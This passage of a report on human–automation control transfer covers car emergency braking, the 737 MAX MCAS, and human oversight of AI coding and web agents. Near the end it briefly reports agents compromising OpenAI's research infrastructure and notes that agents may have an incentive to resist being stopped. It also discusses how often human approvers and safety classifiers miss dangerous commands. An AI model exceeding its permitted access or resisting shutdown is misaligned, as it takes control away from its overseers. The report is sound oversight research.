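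The reported consequences have been worse in heavy lorries. In 2023 NHTSA began investigating false activations in Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, and it later moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then it had 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an injury and one a death. Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* describes a similar analysis of more than 290,000 Hondas, after 412 reports. These are allegations under investigation, and the number of reports also depends on how many vehicles are on the road and how much publicity the problem gets.

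The causes can be mundane. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, explains a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in late 2026. Their radar software failed to save its settings and went back to a default that placed the radar further to the left than it was, so slow or stationary objects in the left lane could appear to be in the truck's path. Paccar, the manufacturer, estimated that only 0.1% of the trucks had the fault and knew of no injuries. Truck drivers have also told regulators that shadows have set off the brakes.

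Sudden braking is not always an automation override. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of 695,000 Teslas, with 1,182 complaints to the regulator and no recorded crashes. The complaints involved cruise control and driver assistance. If the car was already controlling its speed when it braked, the system made a driving error but did not take control from the driver.

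### Why fewer false activations mean more missed ones

False activations are hard to eliminate because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that in ten years a car has one emergency in which its driver would otherwise crash. It also passes 100,000 things that look a little like an obstacle in its path, such as a parked car on the outside of a bend. If it brakes wrongly for one in 10,000 of them, it will still have ten false activations for every real one. To have just one false activation, it would have to brake wrongly for only one in 100,000.

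A designer can get closer to that by requiring more evidence before the car brakes. The car could wait until the obstacle is nearer, track it for longer, or brake only if the radar and the camera agree. Each option also delays or prevents braking in some real emergencies, such as when a pedestrian steps out suddenly or only one sensor can detect her in the dark. Uber's one-second pause before braking was an extreme case, since it used up most of the time the car had left.

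Hyundai chose the other side of the trade-off. According to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026), it described its software as "conservatively tuned", which here seems to have meant braking at an early sign of danger. Which side is better depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Braking for a shadow at 30 km/h on an empty street is annoying, but doing so on a motorway with a lorry close behind could kill someone. It is therefore reasonable to design a system to need more evidence before braking at high speed, or to brake lightly at first and increase to full force only as the evidence gets stronger.

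Better sensors and software are the only way to reduce both kinds of mistake at once, and progress has been slower than regulators hoped. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended a rule that requires emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. Large manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026 the agency proposed to give them until 2031 in a press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, though the title makes the extension sound final. Almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, but the rule requires it to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), and in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency also asked for data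 on false activations.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group notes that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. A strict rule with a near deadline might push manufacturers to make their systems more sensitive before making them more accurate, but every year of delay leaves weaker systems in new cars.

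### When a system should step in, and how people take it

Wintersberger and colleagues list four situations in which a car might take control from its driver. The car has to assess the driver to identify all but the last, which it can identify mainly from the road.

| Trigger | Example | Nearest existing system |
|---|---|---|
| acute health risk | a stroke or seizure | emergency stop |
| severe loss of driving performance | exhaustion or drunkenness | emergency stop, once the driver no longer responds |
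| aggressive driving that could provoke a crash | driving very close to the car in front | speed limiter, which only restricts her |
| imminent crash | a queue the driver hasn't seen | emergency braking |

They describe such intervention as "paternalism" and think drivers are unlikely to accept it, though they acknowledge that some drivers' medical conditions could make it necessary. They cite no experiment for this prediction, which also seems too broad because drivers would have to accept very different things under the four triggers. Emergency braking takes over one task for a second or two, and the driver would usually agree to it if she had seen the danger. A car that takes control because it classifies her as too aggressive to drive overrules someone who is awake, able to drive and likely to disagree.

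Lu and colleagues recommend that automation act without a person's consent only when the person would otherwise be hurt. An imminent crash and a seizure at the wheel clearly meet that condition. Tiredness and aggression make harm more likely but not certain, so the rule can't be applied to them until someone decides how likely the harm has to be.

Complaints are the closest thing to evidence of how drivers react, but they are a biased sample because people have more reason to write to a regulator when their car brakes for a shadow than when it brakes for a child. Crash figures are more reassuring in one respect. If drivers follow more closely because they expect the system to prevent a crash, the 49% figure already accounts for the extra front-to-rear crashes. Crash figures don't show whether drivers like the system or switch it off.

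How a person reacts probably depends on what the system takes control of. Drivers can resist automated steering more easily than automated braking, and those in van Dintel's urgent takeovers did so when the guidance turned the wheel against them. Many cars therefore treat a firm push on the accelerator or a sharp turn of the wheel as a sign that the driver is alert, and stop intervening. This works if the driver means to do it, but if she is frightened and has pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, the car stops intervening when she most needs it to brake.

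A driver who hasn't seen a hazard can't tell a correct intervention from a false one, because in both cases the car brakes hard for no reason she knows of. If a child runs into the road and is back on the pavement before she looks up, she may conclude that the system is faulty and switch it off. This is a good reason for a car to give its driver an explanation after overruling her, as Wintersberger and colleagues say it should. The explanation should come after the braking, when she has time to take it in, and it could be as simple as a camera image of the hazard.

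## Who should have the last word

When a car steers or brakes against its driver, one of them has to yield. Suppose the woman on the motorway is steering for herself and starts to change lanes. The car detects a faster car coming up behind and turns the wheel back, and she pushes harder. If both persist, the one whose input takes effect has the last word, or final authority. A system can start an override without having final authority. Emergency braking is an example if it starts without the driver's consent but stops when she presses the accelerator firmly.

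Under human-centred automation, a long-standing principle in aviation, the person has the last word. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that this is right in some situations and wrong in others.

### The case for the person

The usual argument for giving people the last word is that a driver answers for what her car does, so it would be unfair to let a machine overrule her and then blame her for the result. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". But fairness only requires responsibility to match authority, so giving the system the last word is also fair if its makers answer for what it does. Final authority also doesn't help someone who has no time to use it, and Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming an operator for an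 accident just because she formally had full authority. The argument also leaves out pedestrians, and knowing whom to blame does not make them safer.

One argument for giving people the last word is that they notice things sensors miss. A driver can see that a police officer is waving her across a solid line, or that the object in the road is a plastic bag. But sensors also detect things that people miss, such as a car in the blind spot. The argument therefore holds only when the driver has the better information, and she may not know when that is.

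The third premise is that a person can tell when the system is wrong. A computer that relies on a single sensor can't tell when that sensor is faulty, whereas a pilot can compare the reading with other instruments and the view outside. To do this she has to be paying attention, know what the system is doing and have enough time. People who have been watching automation for an hour have often stopped paying attention. The premise is more convincing in an automation override, because the person was performing the task until the system stepped in.

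### The case for the system

If a driver who has fainted keeps the last word, nobody decides what the car does. But the car may wrongly classify an alert driver as unconscious. That error matters less if she can cancel the override, which a driver who has fainted won't try to do. Incapacity therefore justifies a system that takes control without being asked, but usually not one that the driver can't override. The exception is a person who is working the controls involuntarily, such as a driver having a seizure with her foot on the accelerator.

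If a car overrides a driver who hasn't noticed a hazard, she would probably agree to the override if she had noticed it. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, argues on similar grounds that a car needs authority to step in when its driver has misread the situation. But the car can't observe what the driver knows, and she may have seen the hazard and correctly dismissed it.

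A driver may also see the hazard but not react in time to avoid it. This is a good reason for the system to act, but if the system is wrong, she won't have time to correct it either. If an intervention lasts half a second, the system has the last word in practice, regardless of what is written in the manual, so safety depends on how accurate the system is.

### Warning the driver or acting for her

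Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to compare a car that warns its driver with one that acts. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The car has to detect the hazard and also detect that she isn't braking. If it only warns her, she then has to respond:

chance that a warning prevents the accident = P(car detects hazard) × P(car detects inaction) × P(driver responds)

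If the car brakes by itself, the last term disappears. Suppose that the car detects 95% of hazards and 99% of cases of inaction, that drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, and that the car wrongly detects a hazard in 1% of safe situations.

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| accidents prevented when the driver does nothing | 75% | 94% |
| false interventions in safe situations | 1% | 1% |

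Automatic braking prevents more accidents than warnings do, whatever values are assumed, as long as some drivers fail to respond to warnings. It brakes unnecessarily exactly as often as a warning system gives false warnings, but Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that unnecessary braking does more harm, since the car may be hit from behind.

In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Her car has to infer what she intends, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is safe. It can warn her or resist her steering. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but she can push through. With hard protection, the car ignores her steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, because the other two work only if she gives up the manoeuvre. If the car wrongly judges the lane unsafe,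 a warning only annoys her and soft protection makes her push harder, but hard protection stops a safe lane change.

The formulas support a narrower conclusion than Inagaki and Sheridan's claim that transfers started by the machine are "indispensable" for avoiding such accidents. They assume that the car's action always succeeds once begun and that its two kinds of detection fail independently. They also include no measure of harm. Acting prevents more accidents than warning almost by definition, since it removes a step that can fail. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often the car is wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

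Inagaki and Sheridan also describe simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai on both cases. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The simulated car never made an error, so false interventions can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them doing what they want. They recommend letting the driver take back authority, as soft protection does.

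### When inaction is evidence

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the driver's inaction is a condition for the car to step in, but it can also be evidence that there is no hazard. Suppose drivers act on 80% of real hazards and 5% of false ones. If the car rates a hazard as 50% likely and the driver does nothing, the probability of a real hazard falls to about 17%.

Out of 200 such detections, 100 are real and 100 are false. Drivers do nothing in 20 of the real cases and 95 of the false ones. Once the car has registered her inaction, the probability of a hazard is therefore

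20 / (20 + 95) ≈ 17%

Whether the car should act depends on the costs. The table gives the total cost over the 115 cases in which drivers do nothing, assuming that action by the car prevents all of the harm and that a driver who has done nothing so far will continue to do nothing.

| Cost of a false action | Cost of a missed hazard | Total if the car always acts | Total if it never acts | Better choice |
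|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 2,000 | act |
| 50 | 100 | 4,750 | 2,000 | don't act |

The first row might describe a brief slowdown on an empty street, and the second an emergency stop with a lorry close behind. In general, acting is better when the probability of a hazard is above

cost of false action / (cost of false action + cost of missed hazard)

which is about 1% in the first row and 33% in the second. In the second row, a car that ignored the driver's inaction would act, because 50% is above 33%. Taking account of it reverses the decision.

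This works only if she is watching the road. If she is looking at her phone, she might act on just 10% of real hazards and 5% of false ones. Her inaction then lowers the probability of a real hazard only to 49%, and the car should act even at the higher cost. The car can therefore use a camera that tracks her eyes to decide how much weight to give her inaction, and it shouldn't defer to her if she hasn't looked.

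### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, have chosen different ways to keep aircraft within the flight envelope. In normal operation, an Airbus has hard protection, which means the pilot can't exceed the limits. The Boeing 777 has soft protection, which makes the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit but lets the pilot exceed it by applying more force.

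With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull all the way back at once, without having to feel for the point at which the aircraft would stall. Soft limits are useful in an emergency that the designers didn't foresee. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control at 41,000 feet and recovered at about 9,500, pulling out at roughly five times the force of gravity. The pullout put about twice the load on the aircraft that it was designed to carry in normal service. It bent the wings and damaged the tail, but everyone survived. A hard limit might have prevented that recovery, although automatic protection might also have prevented the dive.

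It is hard to tell from accident rates which approach is safer, because both makers' aircraft rarely crash and they differ in many other ways. Neither company follows its approach without exception. An Airbus loses some of its limits when sensors fail, as happened on Air France 447. Boeing has fitted a system that moves the rudder by itself when one engine loses power during take-off. The system also moves the pedals, so the pilots can feel what it is doing.

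### The 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could undo each action of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), but it kept acting. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could move the tail back with switches on their control columns, but MCAS then reset and lowered the nose again if the sensor still indicated too steep an angle.

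On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was faulty. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the captain countered nose-down movements by MCAS, an automated flight-control system, more than 20 times before giving control to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew could have stopped MCAS by following a checklist that included switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The Indonesian investigators faulted the first officer for not following it.

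They also faulted the design. According to AIN's *Lion Air crash report cites failures Boeing, FAA and crew* (2019), the decision to let MCAS depend on one sensor rested on assumptions about crew responses that were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. One was that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and this crew took longer. Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for it.

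The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, came after pilots had learned about MCAS. The flight lasted six minutes. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the crew found it increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to oppose MCAS.

The official accounts of this crash disagree about the crew's role. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS. The US investigators at the NTSB (2022) published their own comments after the Ethiopian final report left them out, arguing that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. They also pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every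 operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions but had not required formal training.

The pilots formally had final authority, because the procedure allowed them to switch the system off. The investigators disagree about whether the pilots could use that authority with several alarms sounding and the aircraft accelerating. An override gives people the last word only if they know about it, can carry it out in the time available and don't have to repeat it every few seconds.

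The software also made no use of what the pilots were doing. Suppose that a system calculates a 99% probability that its intervention is correct, and that pilots resist one in ten correct interventions and nine in ten false ones. That probability should fall to 92% after a pilot resists once and to 12% after three times. The 12% figure assumes that each correction is independent evidence. A confused pilot could make the same mistake repeatedly, so the true fall would be smaller, but more than 20 corrections should still have counted as evidence against the intervention.

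The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US regulator's review of the aircraft's return to service, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The redesigned software compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate a steep angle. Boeing kept the automation override, but pilots can now always counter it by pulling on the control column.

### Robots with two drivers

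A disagreement can also continue because neither agent has the last word. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a wheeled robot that a person could steer remotely or leave to navigate by itself. In one condition only the operator could switch between these modes, while in another, control software could also switch them whenever the robot seemed to be making poor progress towards its goal.

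Twelve people used the robot to search a floor of a university building for hazard signs and for soft toys that represented victims (a meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one).

| Who could switch modes | Average time for the search | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (remote steering only) | 366 s | none |
| operator only | 328 s | 9.1 |
| operator and software | 350 s | 15.1, of which the software made 3.4 |

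Only the difference between the first two times is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that giving the software authority slowed the search. The increase in switching, however, is significant. The operators themselves made about 11.7 switches when the software could intervene, compared with 9.1 when it couldn't, which suggests they were often reversing its decisions.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a difference in goals. The software measured progress towards the centre of each room, but some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it. The software treated these detours as failures and switched to autonomous navigation, and the operators switched back. The software couldn't intervene again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but this pause was too short to end the conflict. Participants said they generally trusted the software, though they sometimes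 found it intrusive.

Searches took longer when the software made more switches. Conflict with the software may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. An earlier simulator experiment had favoured giving both agents authority, but its tasks were simpler and operators rarely had a reason to leave the planned route. Shared authority seems to work when both agents have the same goal, which is also when it matters least who has the last word.

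### Three compromises

Lu and colleagues argue that automation should act without consent only to prevent someone from being hurt. They add two criteria adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. If a collision is imminent, the automation should take control to prevent it or make it less severe. The car should also try to avoid damage to itself, but not by harming anyone or going against the driver's orders. Their rule would exclude the robot's interventions, since nobody was in danger when an operator stopped to read a sign.

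The rule is less help with the 737 MAX, because MCAS acted on data that indicated a dangerous angle, and a computer applying the rule to the same data could have reached the same decision. The rule also covers only when a system may start an override, not who prevails if the person resists. Lu and colleagues hold that whoever is in control is responsible for driving safely. Software can't be responsible, so the manufacturer would be responsible during an override. It should also stay responsible for a short time after the driver regains control, because she may be left with a situation she didn't create, such as a skid that started when the car braked for a shadow.

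Soft protection lets the stronger input prevail. It suits cases in which the person may know something the system doesn't, because she can insist without finding a switch. Extra force is some evidence that she means it, but not that she is right. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may press very hard. She must also be strong enough to apply the force needed, and the Ethiopian crew no longer were. She should bear more of the responsibility for the result if she understands the resistance and pushes through it, and the designer should bear more if she can't overcome it.

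Chiou and colleagues propose that the operator and the software negotiate before control passes between them. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to give up control, and the software could insist on a switch in a critical situation. The software could also give its reason for switching, which might have revealed that it was measuring progress towards the wrong place. Negotiation still needs a rule for when neither side gives way. It also takes time, so it could work for a robot that can wait several seconds but not for a car about to hit something.

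Some airliners already use a simple form of negotiation when cabin pressure falls dangerously. The system warns the crew and begins a countdown. If they neither cancel it nor take any control action, the aircraft turns off its route and descends to an altitude where people can breathe. The crew's inaction is a reason for the system to intervene because pilots short of oxygen may be unconscious, whereas the attentive driver's inaction in the earlier example was a reason to hold back. A designer therefore has to establish why people are likely not to respond before treating silence as consent.

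Negotiation also leaves a record of what the system proposed and how the person replied, which helps establish responsibility. If she rejects a clear warning and crashes, she had both the authority and the information to decide. If she never answers, investigators need to know whether she could hear the warning and had time to respond. A recorder therefore has to log who was in control, what each agent was trying to do, how hard the person resisted and what information the system had given her.

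## How control passes between people and AI agents on a computer

A person can give control to an AI agent and take it back many times during a single task. Coding agents read files, edit code and run commands, and web agents click and type in a browser. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. After a few minutes, the agent stops to ask whether it may install extra software. She agrees, and it continues. Later she notices it editing the wrong file, so she presses the stop key and makes the change herself.

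| Kind | On a computer |
|---|---|
| Handover | the user assigns a task, or lets the agent act without asking for approval |
| Takeover | the agent stops and asks the user for a decision, a password or permission |
| Human override | the user interrupts the agent or takes the mouse |
| Automation override | no clear deliberate counterpart |

The agent's question counts as a takeover because the work stops until the person answers. If the agent mentioned a doubt and kept working, control would not pass to the person.

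She may take over only a single decision. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, separates planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Its paper *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A person who assigns a task therefore hands over most of the execution but keeps most of the planning.

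An interruption can be equally narrow. If the developer stops the agent, types a correction and lets it continue, she takes back the decision about what happens next and then hands the work over again. If she sends the correction while the agent keeps working, she only gives it a new target, like a driver who changes the set speed on cruise control.

Users correct an agent's output more often than they interrupt its work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it. They pushed back on its output in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure, but by then the agent had usually stopped and there was nothing to override. According to *The Work Behind Delegation*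 (2026), developers also repair the result by hand when the change is simple or when they expect more prompting to be inefficient.

### How this differs from driving

A car keeps moving while its driver prepares to take over, but a coding agent can usually wait an hour for an answer without causing harm. A few seconds can determine whether a driver takes over safely, but they seldom matter for a coding agent unless it is, for example, halfway through changing a live website.

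The harder part is finding out what the agent has done. A driver can see much of what she needs through the windscreen, but a developer has to work out what happened from a record. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Reading the code isn't enough either, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

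One person may also supervise several agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own, and that a growing number ran four or more agents at once. If each of four agents stops to ask a question every 15 minutes, and the user needs three minutes to work out what the agent has done and reply, she spends 12 of every 15 minutes answering. A fifth agent would take up the other three minutes, leaving her no time to notice an agent that should have stopped but hasn't.

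### What Anthropic's usage records show

The largest study of these transfers is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product, but they could examine only single actions by the customers' agents. An AI model classified the material, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying records by hand.

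Claude Code at that time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. With full auto-approval, it ran without asking.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they watch more closely. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she stops requiring approvals, she can stop the agent partway only by interrupting it. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

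The experienced users were also unusually active. The figure of over 40% applies to people who had reached 750 sessions, and the data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users had to average about five sessions a day to reach that number by the time of publication. Some of them may have been more willing to waive approvals from the start.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

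| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | to supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| to gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| to clarify a vague request | 13% | they had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| to get passwords or access | 12% | they wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
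| to get approval before acting | 11% | to change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only the two 7% reasons clearly describe people carrying on with the work themselves. Much more often, they stopped the agent to redirect it.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, so an outside comparison is useful. Baumann and colleagues found an interruption rate of 4.5%, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users, although about 69% of their data also came from Claude Code. Unlike Anthropic, they give the impression that agents seldom ask questions, reporting that they "rarely" stop for clarification. Both accounts could be true if questions are only a little more common than interruptions. A high rate of questions wouldn't show good judgement, since Anthropic concedes that some may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

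### Permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This makes step-by-step approval look weak, but it doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful person will approve 97 of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, so they don't agree to everything.

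An experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that decides whether an action is safe.

| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
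|---|---|
| tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
| either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Adding a human check to the automatic one would have gained less than one percentage point. The testers also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Bainbridge would have expected this decline in people checking a system that is nearly always right.

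The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a useless classifier that blocked every command would have got a perfect score by stopping all 1,053 dangerous ones.

The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the weakness extends beyond paid testers. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more. The 203 respondents were not a representative sample, but they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

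Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval, which is a takeover. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its apps.

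Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypassed permission checks, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automatic check was no check at all. This is a good argument for an automatic check, though Anthropic was again testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

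The handover is also easier to overlook when auto mode is the default, because the user gives up step-by-step approval without pressing anything. Anthropic shows a notice, but a user who misses it may think the lack of prompts means the agent has done nothing worth asking about, which would be a form of mode confusion.

### When people step in on the web

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied interventions at the level of individual clicks in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 tasks with a web agent. The researchers set ten, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. The agent ran in the *CowPilot* browser extension (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which highlights each action before the agent takes it. Users could let the agent proceed, pause it or act themselves.

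| Average per task | Agent's steps | User's steps | Agent's time | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set by the researchers | 7.1 | 1.6 | 93 s | 24 s |
| chosen by the participant | 6.1 | 0.9 | 72 s | 14 s |

The study reports 1,476 user steps in total, about three times as many as these averages imply for 400 tasks, so it is unclear how much of the work people did.

Participants stepped in for three main reasons. First, the agent had made a mistake or was repeating a useless action. Second, it had gone against a preference that the user might not have mentioned or even thought of. For example, someone who wants toothpaste may not realise that the brand matters until the agent picks the wrong one. Third, the agent needed help with things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus and the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A few participants also stopped the agent early to prevent a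 mistake they couldn't undo.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups and called one "takeover", although all the interventions are human overrides in this report's terms.

| Group | When they stepped in | How often they gave control back |
|---|---|---|
| takeover | seldom, usually late | low |
| hands-on | often, fairly late | medium |
| collaborative | selectively, earlier | high |
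| hands-off | hardly ever | not applicable |

The paper gives no overall percentage for how often control returned to the agent. It counts control as returned only if the agent takes at least one more step, so someone who steps in to make the final click cannot give control back, because the task is over. The "takeover" group's low rate may therefore partly reflect how late they acted rather than a reluctance to let the agent continue.

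The researchers also trained models to predict when a user was about to step in. An agent that predicted this correctly could ask first, replacing a human override with a takeover. Their best model was correct on about 85% of steps, roughly the same as always predicting that the user would not step in. The model predicted only 8 of the 37 interventions in the test, and half of the interventions it predicted did not happen.

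Even so, 16 people who used an agent with this kind of prediction rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the original. The two sets of ratings come mostly from different people, because 12 of the 16 had never used the original. The new agent asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention, so users may have liked being interrupted less, whether or not it asked at the right moments.

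These web tasks took about two minutes. For longer work, OpenAI reported in September 2026 on tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents over the previous six months. Among tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours and that an AI classifier judged successful, more than half involved at least one human intervention. This figure counts both interventions that the agent requested and those it didn't. It also excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how many failures a timely intervention would have prevented.

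### What a clean stop requires

A stop button is easy to provide, but the agent may be partway through a task when the user presses it. Suppose it is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and has moved 6,000. If it stops instantly, it may leave one record half written. If it finishes the current record first, every record is intact, but the records are split between two databases. If it finishes the whole job, the user hasn't stopped it. The best choice depends on why the user pressed the button, and the agent may not have that information. Finishing the current record is a sensible default unless writing that record is what causes the harm.

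She may then want to undo what the agent did, which programmers call rollback. The agent needs to have kept a copy of the old state, or a record of each change and how to reverse it. This works well for edited files and not at all for an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by customers' agents were irreversible. But if such actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a

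1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain tasks, so most long runs would contain none and a few would contain many. An agent should do the reversible work first and ask before the step that it can't undo.

If the user gives the work back, the agent has to find out what she changed. Suppose she moved 500 of the remaining records by hand. An agent that resumes from its old plan will move them again and create duplicates. The agent needs to check both databases before continuing, much as a driver needs to look at the road before taking the wheel.

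Sometimes stopping one agent isn't enough. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Such a shutdown doesn't rely on each agent's cooperation, which matters because an agent may have an incentive to resist. But it also halts harmless work and can't reverse what has already happened.

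Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating the controls that agents offer their users, just as the law already requires an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They examined 22 systems and identified six features that regulators could require. One lets the user interrupt the agent and act in its place. They note that this works only if the agent halts cleanly and properly handles actions that are under way or just finished.

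They would regulate because developers might otherwise remove such features for convenience or under market pressure. They would start with the features that companies have the least commercial reason to build, and have independent evaluators check that each one works. By that standard, a stop button is not urgent, since customers want one. Clean halting and rollback deserve more attention, because customers can see the button before buying but may discover how well the product halts and rolls back only after something has gone wrong. An evaluator could interrupt an agent at random points in a database transfer and check the state of the data.

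Feng and colleagues analysed interfaces and did not test whether such rules would make anyone safer. They are cautious about "watch mode", in which the user must directly supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's. They compare it to requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which doesn't make them pay attention. Anthropic likewise argues against requiring a person to approve every action. Its later experiment supports that view, though Anthropic sells agents and would be expected to hold it. A rule that agents must stop properly when told to would not depend on people staying alert through hundreds of prompts.

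### Working in the same file

A user can sometimes do part of the work without stopping the agent. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had professional designers share a file with an agent in Figma, a design program. In their first study, with ten designers, the agent couldn't distinguish the designers' changes from its own. It sometimes misinterpreted or reversed an edit, and the designers became reluctant to step in.

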